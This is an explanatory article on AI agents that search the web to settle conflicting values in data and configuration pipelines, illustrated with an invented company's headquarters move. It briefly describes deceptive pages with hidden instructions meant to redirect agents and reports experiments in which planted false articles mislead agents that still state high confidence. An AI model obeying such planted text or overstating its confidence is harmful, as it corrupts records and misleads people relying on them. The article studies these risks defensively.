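# Web search by AI agents to settle conflicting information in automated data and configuration pipelines, and the risks of unverified sources

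## Background: how a search result becomes a decision

A data pipeline is a chain of programs that takes in records from several places, cleans and combines them, and passes the result to another program or a person. A bank may use one to produce its table of corporate customers every night, with nobody looking at the individual rows. Other pipelines collect recommended settings, write them into a configuration file and start a server with it.

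*Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (Steiner and Bizer, 2026) splits the work of combining data into four steps. The pipeline works out which columns in the different sources mean the same thing, converts the values to one format, finds the records that describe the same real-world thing, and merges those records into one. The merging step, called data fusion, exposes conflicts, which are cases where two or more sources give incompatible answers to what appears to be one question. Once the pipeline has matched three records to one company, it has to resolve any disagreement among them because the finished table has room for only one value per field.

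Conflicts like this also arise outside merging. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) includes handling missing values in data cleaning, and a program that looks outside the dataset to fill an empty cell may find two candidate values. A program that configures a database server may find one guide that recommends a timeout of thirty seconds and another that recommends five.

Conflicts can be very common even in data that should be clean. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) studied stock quotes and flight information because they expected few errors there. They collected data from 55 stock websites and 38 flight websites during 2011 and matched the columns by hand where they could. For 70% of the items, the sites gave more than one value. The figure is too old to estimate the rate on today's web, but it comes from fields where a wrong value can make someone lose money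 or miss a flight.

Pipelines have long handled such cases with a resolution rule, a fixed way of choosing among conflicting values. The options in the software library that Steiner and Bizer used include majority vote, the median, the most recent value and a preference for the most accurate source. Rules take little compute and their errors are fairly predictable, but they can use only the values already in the pipeline. Language models allow other arrangements. In Steiner and Bizer's pipeline, the model configures the rules and ordinary code does the merging. In *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026), the model chooses the value without outside tools. A pipeline can also let the model search for information outside it. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions such as searches or commands and reading their results. The scaffold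 is the program around the model that sets its prompts, its tools and the limits on their use.

### One conflict, one run

Halden Instruments, an invented company, moved its headquarters from Leeds to York in 2024. Two databases list the headquarters as Leeds and one lists it as York. The pipeline is building a table that describes the end of 2022, so Leeds is the right value. The date that a value should describe is called its as-of date, and all the errors in the Halden example arise from it.

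The run starts when the pipeline finds that the three records don't match and passes the case to an agent. The scaffold writes a prompt containing the company's name, the column heading, the competing values and a request to find the correct one. If the heading is just "headquarters" and the year appears only in the name of the file, the prompt doesn't show that the question is about 2022.

The model then writes a query, probably something like "Halden Instruments headquarters", but doesn't fetch anything from the web itself. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for searches by its Claude models, the model decides when to search, and Anthropic's servers run the search and return the results. This can happen several times within one request before the model gives a final answer with cited sources.

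A search returns a short list of results. In Anthropic's format, each result has the page's address, title, content and a date, and the model's final answer can cite an excerpt from the page. Other search services return a snippet of a sentence or two, and the scaffold fetches the page text separately. Often the model gets only part of that text. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how search agents cope with unreliable pages, gave its agents the top five Google results and cut each page off at 2,000 tokens, perhaps 1,500 words of English. A sentence near the bottom of a long company history, such as "until 2024 the firm had its head office in Leeds", would have been cut.

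The date in a search result records when the site was last updated, which has little to do with when the fact was true. In Anthropic's sample response, a Wikipedia page dated April 2025 supports a birth date in 1916. A page about Halden that changed last week can be right about York but useless for 2022. The result also has no field for provenance, the record of where a value came from, when, and through which steps, so it won't show whether the page copied its address from a business directory.

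After reading the results, the model either answers or continues looking. OpenAI's current search tool lets its reasoning models run a search, open a page, and find text within a page. Microsoft describes a simpler mode in which the model forwards the user's query straight to the search tool and bases its response on the top-ranked sources. In that mode, the search engine's ranking largely determines which sources the model uses.

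Suppose the agent finds Halden's contact page, a directory entry and a news item about the new building. All of them give York, so the agent answers York and cites the contact page. The pipeline puts York into the table. This is the write step, the point at which an answer changes a record, a setting or an installed program. A person who had asked the same question in a chat window might have remembered at this point that the table was about 2022. The pipeline has no such reader. A plain majority vote over the three databases would have produced Leeds, so here the search has replaced a correct value with a wrong one and attached a citation to it. (A rule that prefers the newest record might well have chosen York too. Rules can get dates wrong as easily as agents can.)

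Most real search sessions are short. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that outside agents sent to a research search service between June and December 2025. Among sessions with more than one query, over 90% had ten steps or fewer, and the fact-seeking sessions examined closely averaged about four queries. Anthropic's documentation says a typical single-fact question takes one to three searches. The value in a cell may therefore rest on a handful of pages, which may also shape the agent's next query. On average, 54% of the new words in a follow-up query had already appeared in the text retrieved so far. This doesn't prove that the agents took the words from that text, and the service searches fixed snapshots of the web, so live sessions may differ. Still, if the first page about Halden mentions a York science park, the next query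 could easily mention it too.

### A private store and the open web

The idea of looking things up before answering is older than these agents. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the approach its name, usually shortened to RAG: the system fetches documents and puts them before the model so that it answers from them. Their store was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words. In one version of their system, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

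$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_{\eta}(z \mid x)\; p_{\theta}(y \mid x, z)$$

The sum runs over the $k$ best-matching passages $z$. The factor $p_{\theta}(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ given the question $x$ and passage $z$. The factor $p_{\eta}(z \mid x)$ is the passage's weight, which depends on how closely a numerical representation of the passage matches one of the question. This weight measures relevance, and no term in the formula measures whether the passage is true. That was tolerable with Wikipedia as the store, since the researchers had chosen the collection and knew what was in it.

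The owner of a store can also choose the date of its contents, which bears directly on Halden. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one. With the 2016 copy of Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy, 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the year didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. An owner who wants answers as of the end of 2022 can, in principle, load a store from that date. The store is also ordinary text, so a person can read it and correct a bad passage.

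*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) replaced the private store with Microsoft's Bing search engine. The researchers trained GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to issue text commands to search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage or stop. At every step the model received a new written summary of where it was, which was its only memory of earlier steps. When browsing ended, it composed an answer from the question and the passages it had quoted. The researchers considered the risk of side effects very low because the model could send queries and follow existing links but could not fill in forms. A pipeline with a write step lacks that protection because it is designed to make changes.

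Later work made searching routine. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) traces the development from ReAct to systems such as Search-R1. ReAct, a 2022 method, used prompting alone to get off-the-shelf models to alternate between reasoning and actions. Systems such as Search-R1 learn to search through reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. Developers can now turn on web search for a large AI company's models by adding a line or two to a request.

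This convenience comes with a loss of control. In live search, the agent retrieves from the open web when the question arises, through a search service that the pipeline's owner does not run. Dong and colleagues stress that the content keeps changing and that proprietary algorithms determine its order. An owner who finds a false passage in a RAG store can delete it. With live search, the owner can block a website, but the same text may appear on ten others. The same query may also return different pages next month, which makes an error hard to reproduce and even harder to repair. An attacker may be able to get false content into live search results just by publishing a page that ranks well, whereas corrupting a private store requires a way into it.

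OpenAI offers a halfway option that limits the tool to cached and indexed pages, so the agent can't fetch live content. OpenAI still controls the index, though, and the pipeline's owner cannot edit it. The reason to accept these drawbacks is that web search covers more than a private store. A private store holds only what someone put into it, and for a small firm like Halden that may be nothing.

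### Mistaken, outdated and deceptive pages

A page can mislead an agent because its author made a mistake, because the facts have changed since the author wrote it, or because the author meant to deceive. Li and colleagues attributed about 30% of the conflicts in their stock and flight data to mistakes and 20% to out-of-date data. Nearly all the rest came from ambiguity, such as sites using the same label for different quantities, where no single page is at fault. Deliberate deception doesn't appear in their tally, but they studied finance and travel sites in 2011, when nobody was writing pages to influence language-model agents.

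Mistakes range from typos to whole sites built with little regard for accuracy. WebGPT sometimes quoted such sites. When asked about wishes made in dreams, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Dong and colleagues collected 8,933 top-ten Google results for queries like those ordinary users might type, and a language model classified 4.3% of them as probable content farms, which publish thin articles to attract search traffic. The operators of such sites don't care whether Halden is in Leeds or York.

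An outdated page was once correct, and its author may have been careful. Whether its age causes an error depends on the as-of date. A neglected directory that still lists Halden in Leeds, though outdated, would have given the pipeline the right answer.

The people who write deceptive pages can anticipate the reader's checks. Dong and colleagues describe a developer who used code from ChatGPT, which had taken it from a scam page on GitHub. The code exposed the developer's private key, and the developer lost about $2,500. Some deceptive pages also contain hidden instructions to the agent, meant to change what it does.

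These pages can look alike. Rousseau and colleagues distinguish whether a source seems credible, based on its style, structure and address, from whether its claims are correct. Readers tend to confuse the two, but a page can have either property without the other. Counting the pages that agree doesn't show which claim is correct either, since Li and colleagues found sites that shared data with one another, often data of low quality.

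Halden's contact page is accurate, current and honest, but the pipeline still ends up with the wrong city because the page lists the current city and the pipeline needs the city for a different date.

Steiner and Bizer ran into the same problem with real companies. They had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, search the web for the correct value of each conflicting attribute, for about thirty well-known entities in each of three case studies. The pipeline used these values as an answer key instead of entering them in the table. It tried different combinations of resolution rules and kept the one that agreed best with the key. For company data, rules chosen this way were right 74.4% of the time on a separate test set, compared with 70.9% without web search and 86.1% when students had compiled the key by hand. Steiner and Bizer trace most of the gap between the searched and hand-compiled keys to attributes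 such as revenue and headquarters city, where the datasets described some point in the past and the model supplied current values. For video games and music, where facts rarely change, the pipeline chose the same rules with or without search.

Each test set held only 15 to 23 entities, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The bigger worry is that a wrong answer in the key can change which rule is chosen, and that rule then applies to every conflict in its column. Steiner and Bizer suggest telling the model what period each source describes, but they did not test whether that closes the gap.

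## Deciding whether a web search can settle the conflict

Halden's error is easiest to prevent before the agent sends its first query. Two values can disagree for reasons that no web page will resolve, and an agent that searches anyway may return something that looks like an answer. The pipeline's owner can do much of the work of identifying such conflicts once per column instead of once per cell, since a column such as "headquarters" tends to produce the same kinds of conflict in every row.

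### Sorting conflicts before a search

It makes sense to check for format differences first, because ordinary code can resolve them. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of converting "7th April 2021" to "20210407". If two databases hold those two strings, they agree on the date, and a search would add nothing. Rounded values need to be compared within a tolerance. Li and colleagues counted two times as equal if they were within ten minutes of each other, and two numbers if they differed by no more than 1% of the column's median. Converted units also need a plausibility check. Steiner and Bizer mention an album length of "2000", which conversion code accepts as 2,000 minutes although the source probably meant seconds.

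If the values still differ, they may describe different things under one name. When Li and colleagues inspected 25 items in each field by hand, they traced 46% of the stock conflicts to differences in meaning. For example, one site reported a quarterly dividend where another reported an annual one. Some flight sites gave take-off as the departure time, while most gave the moment the aircraft left the gate. Another 6% of the stock conflicts came from confusing one company with another. After Sybase's ticker symbol lapsed, a few sites attached it to a firm called Salvepar. A search can help the agent find out how a site defines its figures or whether two records describe the same firm. It can't establish which definition the table needs, so the owner has to write that down.

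The owner also has to supply the as-of date, because two databases can list different locations for Halden and both be right, each for a different year. A web search can settle such a conflict only if some page shows where the company was on that date.

Some facts have no public page. If two internal systems disagree about the credit limit that a bank gave Halden, the answer is in the bank's own files. An agent that searches the web anyway may find something similar and use it. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on 736 questions with retrieved documents. For 128 of them, the documents couldn't support an answer, and the right response was to refuse. The paper scored refusals with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model refuses in most of the cases where it should and seldom elsewhere. Without extra training, no model scored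 above 0.429. After training on examples that judged each document before answering, all four scored at least 0.826. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may refuse more reliably. An owner who marks the credit limit column as private doesn't have to rely on the model to refuse.

Other fields record a choice. When one guide recommends a timeout of thirty seconds and another recommends five, both may be right for the servers they were written for. A search can narrow the options by finding the range that the software accepts and the failures that other users have reported, but how long the company's own customers should wait is a policy decision that someone at the company has to make. Classifications also depend on a choice. Steiner and Bizer's pipeline mapped company industries to GICS, a standard list of industry categories, and until someone has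 chosen such a list, "the correct industry" has no definite meaning. Opinions are even harder to record as a single value. If reviewers disagree about whether Halden is a good employer, a search will mostly find more reviews.

A search is most useful for the remaining conflicts, which are real disagreements about one public fact on one date, where at least one source has made an error. Li and colleagues found three websites with three different scheduled arrival times for American Airlines flight 119 on 8 December 2011. The airline sets its own schedule, so its website could settle the correct time (9:40 pm). Errors like this caused 56% of the flight conflicts they inspected but only 11% of the stock conflicts. How useful a search is therefore depends heavily on the column, and for stock data most of the work would have been clarifying definitions.

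### The taxonomy in DRAGged into Conflicts

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, sorted conflicts by type after the search results had come back, and defined how a model should respond to each type. They collected 458 queries with an average of about nine search results each. Two annotators labelled every case independently and then resolved their differences, and a third reviewed the result.

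| Type | Queries | Expected response | Nearest kind of pipeline conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly | Same fact in different formats |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the compatible answers | Different things under one name |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Summarise the views neutrally | Matter of opinion |
| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the up-to-date value | Different as-of dates |
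| Misinformation | 5 | Disregard the inaccurate source | Factual error |

The counts reflect the queries that the researchers picked, so they don't show how common each type is on the web.

The taxonomy suits a person asking questions in a chat window, but a pipeline that copied it unchanged would mishandle dates. Someone who asks how many countries recognise same-sex marriage now needs the latest value, but in a table about the end of 2022, preferring the latest value would wrongly replace Leeds with York. The taxonomy also has no category for policy choices or private facts. The annotators never used their "other" label, but the researchers removed 18 queries for which Google had returned nothing relevant, and a question about Halden's credit limit would probably have been removed too.

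One of their examples shows why an agent can misjudge the type of a conflict. The query "When did Toyota first come?" produced snippets with dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles were about different events, such as the creation of a company division or the release of a first car. An agent that had only the snippets could easily mistake the different dates for a factual error and search for the "right" year.

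Models were mediocre at naming the type of conflict, even when given longer passages and the definitions. Of the five models Cattan and colleagues tested, the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 65.3% of the time and the worst 53.1%. People do better. Mishra and colleagues used the same five types, and their reviewers agreed on 95% of the candidate cases for their benchmark and 83% of the training cases. Newer models have probably closed some of the gap. In a pipeline, though, the deciding information is often a column definition or a date that isn't in the search results, so even a better model can't recover it from them.

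Models handle a conflict better when they know its type. When Cattan and colleagues gave the models the correct label, the share of responses that followed the expected behaviour rose by 24 percentage points on average. When a model had to predict the label itself in a separate step, the gain was 9 points. For questions that had a correct answer, the share of responses that contained it stayed near 90% throughout. That figure overstates how well the models would do in a pipeline, because it also counts responses that give a wrong answer next to the right one. A reader might work out which is right, but a table cell has room for only one. For example, when asked when season five of the series *Prison Break* came out, one model gave the correct premiere date, 4 April 2017, and then added that the season was released on 30 May.

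### Resolution rules that need no search

Many of the conflicts that remain after sorting still don't need a web search. *Conflict Handling Strategies in an Integrated Information System* (Bleiholder and Naumann, 2006) catalogues the common rules for resolving conflicts, such as "cry with the wolves" (take the majority value) and "trust your friends" (take the value from a preferred source). Each rule requires something from the data that the pipeline can check for.

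Majority vote needs a clear majority of sources that reached their values independently. In Li and colleagues' stock data, more than half of the sources agreed on a value for 73% of the items, and for those items the value was right 98% of the time. When only about a tenth of the sources backed the leading value, it was right 43% of the time. In the flight data, a leading value backed by 50 to 60% of the sources was right only half the time, largely because some sites had copied wrong values from others. A pipeline can therefore reasonably accept a value that leads by a wide margin and hold back one that leads narrowly, provided it has some information about which sources copy from others. Majority vote also fails for fields with several correct values. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* found that majority vote recovered only 47% of the true names in a dataset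 of book authors.

The median suits numbers that measure the same quantity with some noise, and a single extreme value has little effect on it. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, most sites gave a figure of 76 million and one gave 76 billion. With two sites at 76 million and one at 76 billion, the median is 76 million, while the average is about 25 billion. But if half the sites report quarterly dividends and half report annual ones, the median may match neither. Bleiholder and Naumann point out that when a rule creates a new value, the pipeline usually can't trace it back to one source.

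Choosing the most recent value requires the correct date for each value. The website StockSmart stopped refreshing its data after 1 June 2011, and when Li and colleagues collected its pages in July, only 6% of its values were correct. A pipeline that stamped each record with its download time would have treated those values as fresh. For a table about the past, the rule should instead select the latest value that was valid on or before the as-of date. If the three databases recorded when each address became valid, this version would give Leeds for Halden without a search.

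A trusted source is enough when it has good knowledge of the fact and actually covers the item. Airport websites were 94% accurate on average in the flight data but supplied only 3% of the values, so a pipeline that relied on them would need a fallback almost every time. Bloomberg, an obvious candidate for trust in finance, was only 83% accurate, possibly because it defined some statistics differently from the other sites. That is a reason to choose the trusted source separately for each column. (More elaborate methods weight every source by its estimated accuracy.)

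A language model can also choose among the listed values without searching. On the flight data, the *Single and Multi Truth* study gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the competing values and got an F1 of 0.912, compared with 0.821 for the best of four conventional methods. Some of that lead may come from formatting, since the sites wrote the same time in different ways and the conventional methods compare values as text. Memory seems to have contributed little, because the best score fell only to 0.905 when the researchers replaced the flight numbers with meaningless labels. The choice of model mattered much more. With the prompt that worked best for GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 0.336 because it missed most of the correct values. An owner would have to test the exact model and prompt before relying on this method.

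If no rule fits, the pipeline can keep all the values and pass them on. This is a form of abstention, which leaves the conflict open or sends it to a person.

### Using searches to choose the rules

Steiner and Bizer's experiment shows how much web search helps a pipeline choose among rules like these. Their company data came from the Forbes list of the 2,000 largest public companies, the encyclopedic database DBpedia and a commercial contact service. GPT-5.2 built an answer key from the well-known entities in a random sample of 100 groups of matched records, because these should have true values that are easy to find. It filled in the values once from memory and once by searching, with no limit on searches per value. Graduate students made their own keys of 10 to 23 entities per case by consulting official websites and registries, and they also chose a set of rules by hand.

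The table shows how often each choice of rules gave the correct value on separate test sets.

| Case | Rules chosen by students | Pipeline with students' reference values | Pipeline with the model's memory | Pipeline with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 83.2% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Companies | 80.3% | 86.1% | 70.9% | 74.4% |
| Music | 76.6% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Average | 80.0% | 81.6% | 76.1% | 77.3% |

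Searching improved on memory by 1.2 points on average, and all of the improvement came from the companies. Companies also account for about nine tenths of the average gap that remained between searched and human reference values. The test sets are so small that a difference of a point or two could easily be chance. The gap of almost 12 points for companies deserves more attention, particularly because the students' hand-picked rules also beat the searched ones there.

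The searches cost $20.98 of the $27.25 spent configuring all three pipelines, whereas reference values from memory cost 60 cents. The search cost is still very small compared with the 58 hours of human work that Steiner and Bizer estimate for the manual versions. But about $15 of it went on games and music, where the searches changed no rules. An owner could have predicted this by first sorting the columns by whether their values change over time.

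Testing on famous entities may also have made the model's memory look more useful than it would be for lesser-known ones. GPT-5.2 already has plenty of information about Apple, and Steiner and Bizer expect search to help more with obscure or proprietary records that were not in the training data. That seems likely for Halden, although they didn't test this expectation. A rule that works for famous firms may work less well for small ones.

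Current values in the answer key can change which rule is chosen for a table about the past. In an invented example, the reference set has 30 firms, and majority vote and the most-recent rule disagree about where four of them had their headquarters in 2022. Three of the four, including Halden, moved after 2022, so the majority's older city is correct for the table. The fourth moved in 2021, but two of the databases were never updated, so the most recent value is correct. Against correct reference values, majority vote gets three of the four firms right and the most-recent rule gets one. But a web search returns the present city for all four, which matches the newest record every time. With those search results as the answer key, the most-recent rule is scored as right on all four firms and majority vote on none.

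In the real company case, rules chosen on some 30 groups were applied to 1,031 merged records. If the firms in the invented example were typical, the most-recent rule would put the wrong city in about 103 of those records and majority vote in about 34, so three bad reference values would have caused about 70 extra errors. Random mistakes in the reference set would do less harm on average, because they would favour different rules and partly cancel out, whereas as-of date errors all favour the newest value.

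### Why the date gets lost

Steiner and Bizer's suggested remedy of giving the model the time period is sensible, but the model's answer can still fail to reflect a date in the prompt.

Relying on a model's memory instead of searching doesn't avoid the problem, because memory has the same weakness. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) gives the example of asking when, as of 2019, the Tokyo Olympics were due to take place. The correct answer is 2020, but a model may answer 2021 because its memory includes the later postponement. This fits the company results, where memory did even worse than search.

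Agents that do search often leave the date out of the query. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou et al., 2026) studied this in Chinese law, where a court generally has to apply the statute in force at the time of the events. In one example, a defendant's eligibility for probation depends on whether the 2009 or 2023 version of a criminal code article applies. The two test sets each had more than 500 questions that named a year. Existing search agents wrote between 97 and 227 dated queries, while an agent that the researchers trained on dated questions wrote 502 on one set and 537 on the other.

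A dated query can still return recent pages, and a model that ranks the results may move them up. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added made-up publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them by relevance. All seven promoted passages with newer dates, moving the average year of the top ten forward by up to 4.78 years. The effect was weaker in larger models. The study tested no models much newer than GPT-4o, so current models may behave differently.

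A model can choose the wrong page even when it also has the right one. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 144 questions about changing facts. The best system, GPT-5.4 with web search, got 70.1% right. The two leading systems failed most often because other pages distracted them from sufficient evidence. In a controlled test with fixed sets of pages, GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% when it saw only the correct pages and 64.6% when outdated pages came with them. Its score fell to 55.6% when the mix also included pages, often newer ones, that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the whole world. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, lost only two more points from the same change. Choosing the newest page had been a useful shortcut until those pages were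 added. For a table about 2022, that shortcut makes an error more likely, since the newest page about Halden is the one most likely to give York.

A stricter remedy is to block recent pages. One of the systems tested in *TEMPO* (2026), a study of making models reason as if at a past date, used a search service that returned only pages dated before a cutoff. But a page may have been edited since its publication date. Halden's contact page, first published in 2015 and edited after the move, could pass the date filter and still give York. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) describes a further check, in which a model reads each result dated before the cutoff and looks for descriptions of later events. The date filter would also exclude a company history from 2025 that states that the head office was in Leeds until 2024, which is about the best evidence the agent could find.

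Fan and colleagues avoided this problem by recording when each fact was true. Their private store held every historical version of 16 major Chinese statutes, with the dates on which each article took effect and lapsed. The system extracted the date from the question and discarded every version not in force then. When asked to recite an article as it stood in a given year, the agent scored 96.7 out of 100 for matching the official text, compared with 63.3 for the best model without the store. Statutes suit this method unusually well because their amendments have official dates. A company register that dates every change of address could serve the same purpose for Halden, as long as its registered office and headquarters are in the same place.

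## Writing the queries and deciding when to stop searching

Once the owner has decided that a column is worth searching, the agent has to write a short query for each conflict in it. In the Halden run the agent used "Halden Instruments headquarters", which is what most people would type, and got three pages about York. The table compares that query with some alternatives. Halden is invented, so the results are guesses.

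| Query | Likely results | Value for a table about the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Halden Instruments headquarters | Contact page, current directory entries | Favours neither city by name, but favours the present |
| Halden Instruments headquarters York | Pages that mention York | Poor, because it tilts the results towards one candidate |
| Halden Instruments headquarters December 2022 | Some pages from 2022, some recent ones | Better, but the agent must check what date each page describes |
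| Halden Instruments relocation | News about the move | Good, because a story about a move usually gives both cities and a date |
| Halden Instruments company register, change of registered office | Dated official filings | Best, if the registered office is also the headquarters |

When an agent is choosing between York and Leeds, it should avoid searching with only York in the query. Search engines give weight to matching words, so a page that mentions only Leeds will tend to rank lower whichever city is right. To test a candidate, the agent should run the same query once with each city.

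The query needs to state the date explicitly, because words like "current" or "last year" depend on what year the model takes it to be. According to *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), that year is usually within one year of the end of the model's training data. Stating a different year in the prompt shifted the year implied by the model's choice of verb tense only 1.7% of the time. It's safer for the scaffold's code to insert a date such as "December 2022" into the first query than to rely on the model to add it. Hu and colleagues treat a query with the wrong date as a separate type of failure, because it sends the search to the wrong pages before the model has read anything.

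Even a dated query may not be enough. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of questions about laws that had since changed, a model with web search did substantially better on recent questions than on older ones. The study describes its overall evidence of a bias towards recent material as mixed, since only the web condition showed it clearly. Because the agents discussed here also search the web, that result is a good reason to try a register with dated entries early on.

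### How a guess steers the search

The scaffold's prompt for Halden lists the competing values, so the agent has candidate answers before it searches. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured the effect of a wrong candidate. They built 200 small collections of invented documents, each with three supporting the right answer to a question and three supporting a wrong one. In one version, the agent got the plain question. In the other, the user added a wrong guess, said they weren't sure, and asked the agent to check.

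The guess lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and by 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the drop came from the queries. Luna put the guessed name into 79% of its queries, up from 14% without the guess, and the share of runs in which its searches returned any document for the right answer fell from 76% to 20.5%. In the 66 runs where Sol opened a document supporting the right answer, it never gave the guessed name. Three other models usually found and opened the right documents but still followed the guess more often, and MiniMax M2.5 did so in 45% of such runs. The researchers detected no effect on three of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

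The search tool in this experiment matched keywords and returned at most three documents, so a name in the query had more influence than it would on the open web. Pipeline prompts also usually list several candidates, a case Xiao and Yu didn't test, though a list such as "Leeds, Leeds, York" comes close to a guess of Leeds.

The wording of a question can affect the model's answer as well as the search. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), a study of health questions, models did best when the question's wording agreed with the truth, worse when it was neutral and worst when it contradicted the truth.

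Agents also write queries based on the model's own guesses. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu studied agents on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require many steps of browsing. They traced whether the key information in each query first appeared in a retrieved page or in the model's reasoning. More than half of the queries came from the model's reasoning, rising to over 60% in later rounds. When a search returned a page supporting the answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

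The researchers then removed every supporting page from the collection and left the search tool running. On average, the six models got 6.2% of questions right in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. A careful agent would have ignored the useless results and relied on what it already knew.

The researchers conclude that agents often use the web to confirm what they already know. The blocked test supports this fairly well, but the query count is weaker evidence because sensible deductions from earlier pages also count as the model's own reasoning. Search also clearly helped when the pages were available. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% without tools and almost 70% with them.

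Halden is probably too obscure for a model to remember, so the second half of the study is more relevant. The researchers wrote 335 new questions that depended on little-known facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, eleven models scored between 28% and 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp, although people found the two sets of questions about equally hard. Scores on older tests may therefore overstate how well an agent will research a small firm.

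One remedy is to hide the conflicting values from the agent. The scaffold can give the agent the company, the column definition and the date, let it find a value, and have ordinary code compare the result with the databases. If the agent returns Leeds without having seen it in the prompt, that is better evidence than if it had searched for Leeds by name. Hiding the values does lose the benefit of a correct guess in the prompt, which improved accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points in Xiao and Yu's experiment, but the scaffold can't reliably supply a correct guess when the databases conflict.

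Another remedy is to tell the agent to search for evidence against its leading answer. When the question contained a wrong guess, this instruction raised accuracy by 40 points for Sol, 30 for Luna and GLM-5, and 23 for Qwen3-Next. MiniMax became 10.5 points less accurate, even though it opened more of the right documents. The instruction is easy to add, but an owner has to test it on the model in use. Prompting seems to have limits with people too. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found that asking users to correct for their own narrow searches had little effect, while a search tool that returned broader results encouraged them to update their beliefs. The equivalent in a pipeline is for the scaffold to run the neutral, dated and register queries itself every time.

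### The Synthetic Web experiment

Good queries don't help much if the agent settles on the first thing it reads. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested this with four invented worlds containing 15,476 articles on 77 websites. GPT-5 wrote the articles, which concern fictional laws, companies and events. Shah and Ozgur dropped any question that GPT-5 could answer at least twice in four tries without tools, which left 587 questions that an agent could answer only by reading.

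The agents had up to 100 rounds to run searches and open articles. Each search returned ten titles with snippets. Their prompt already included instructions to be sceptical and to compare sources. Each of six models tried every question ten times with normal search and ten times with a false article, written for that topic, at the top of the first search's results. All the true articles remained available.

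| Model | Correct, normal search | Correct, false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In one example, the models had to find the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles give the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gives $8.7 million, cites a made-up review, and calls the correct figure a widespread misreading. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

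GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question with normal search and 6.61 with the false article, so it barely searched more when the evidence conflicted. The models' stated confidence stayed high as their accuracy fell. A scaffold that let the agent stop once it reported 90% confidence would have accepted the $8.7 million figure.

To check that the questions were answerable, the researchers gave people 50 of them from one world, with the same search tool. They scored 98% with normal search and 93% with the false article. The sample was small, and each question came up under both conditions, so some people may have remembered an answer. But the gap between people and GPT-5 is too large for that to explain much of it.

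OpenAI has since replaced all six models with better ones, so the figures don't measure how often a current agent would fail. Shah and Ozgur also tested only the first position, so the experiment can't show whether the same article would have done as much harm further down.

Newer models still stop searching too soon, at least when shopping. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) had agents buy products from simulated online shops. In the largest shop, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of runs when the shop was neutral. When the shop promoted products of its own choosing, Sol never bought the best one in 50 runs, and it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results every time. A scaffold that made the agent pin down the user's objective before browsing and verify its choice before buying raised the success rate from zero to 80%. These numbers won't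 carry over to databases, because a shopper can accept a product that isn't the best, but a database entry for a city has to be correct. Still, an agent that has found one plausible page about Halden could also stop too soon.

### Too few searches and too many

Agents also search for too long. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned paragraphs about unrelated topics. The agents labelled 97% to 100% of these paragraphs useless but mostly kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions.

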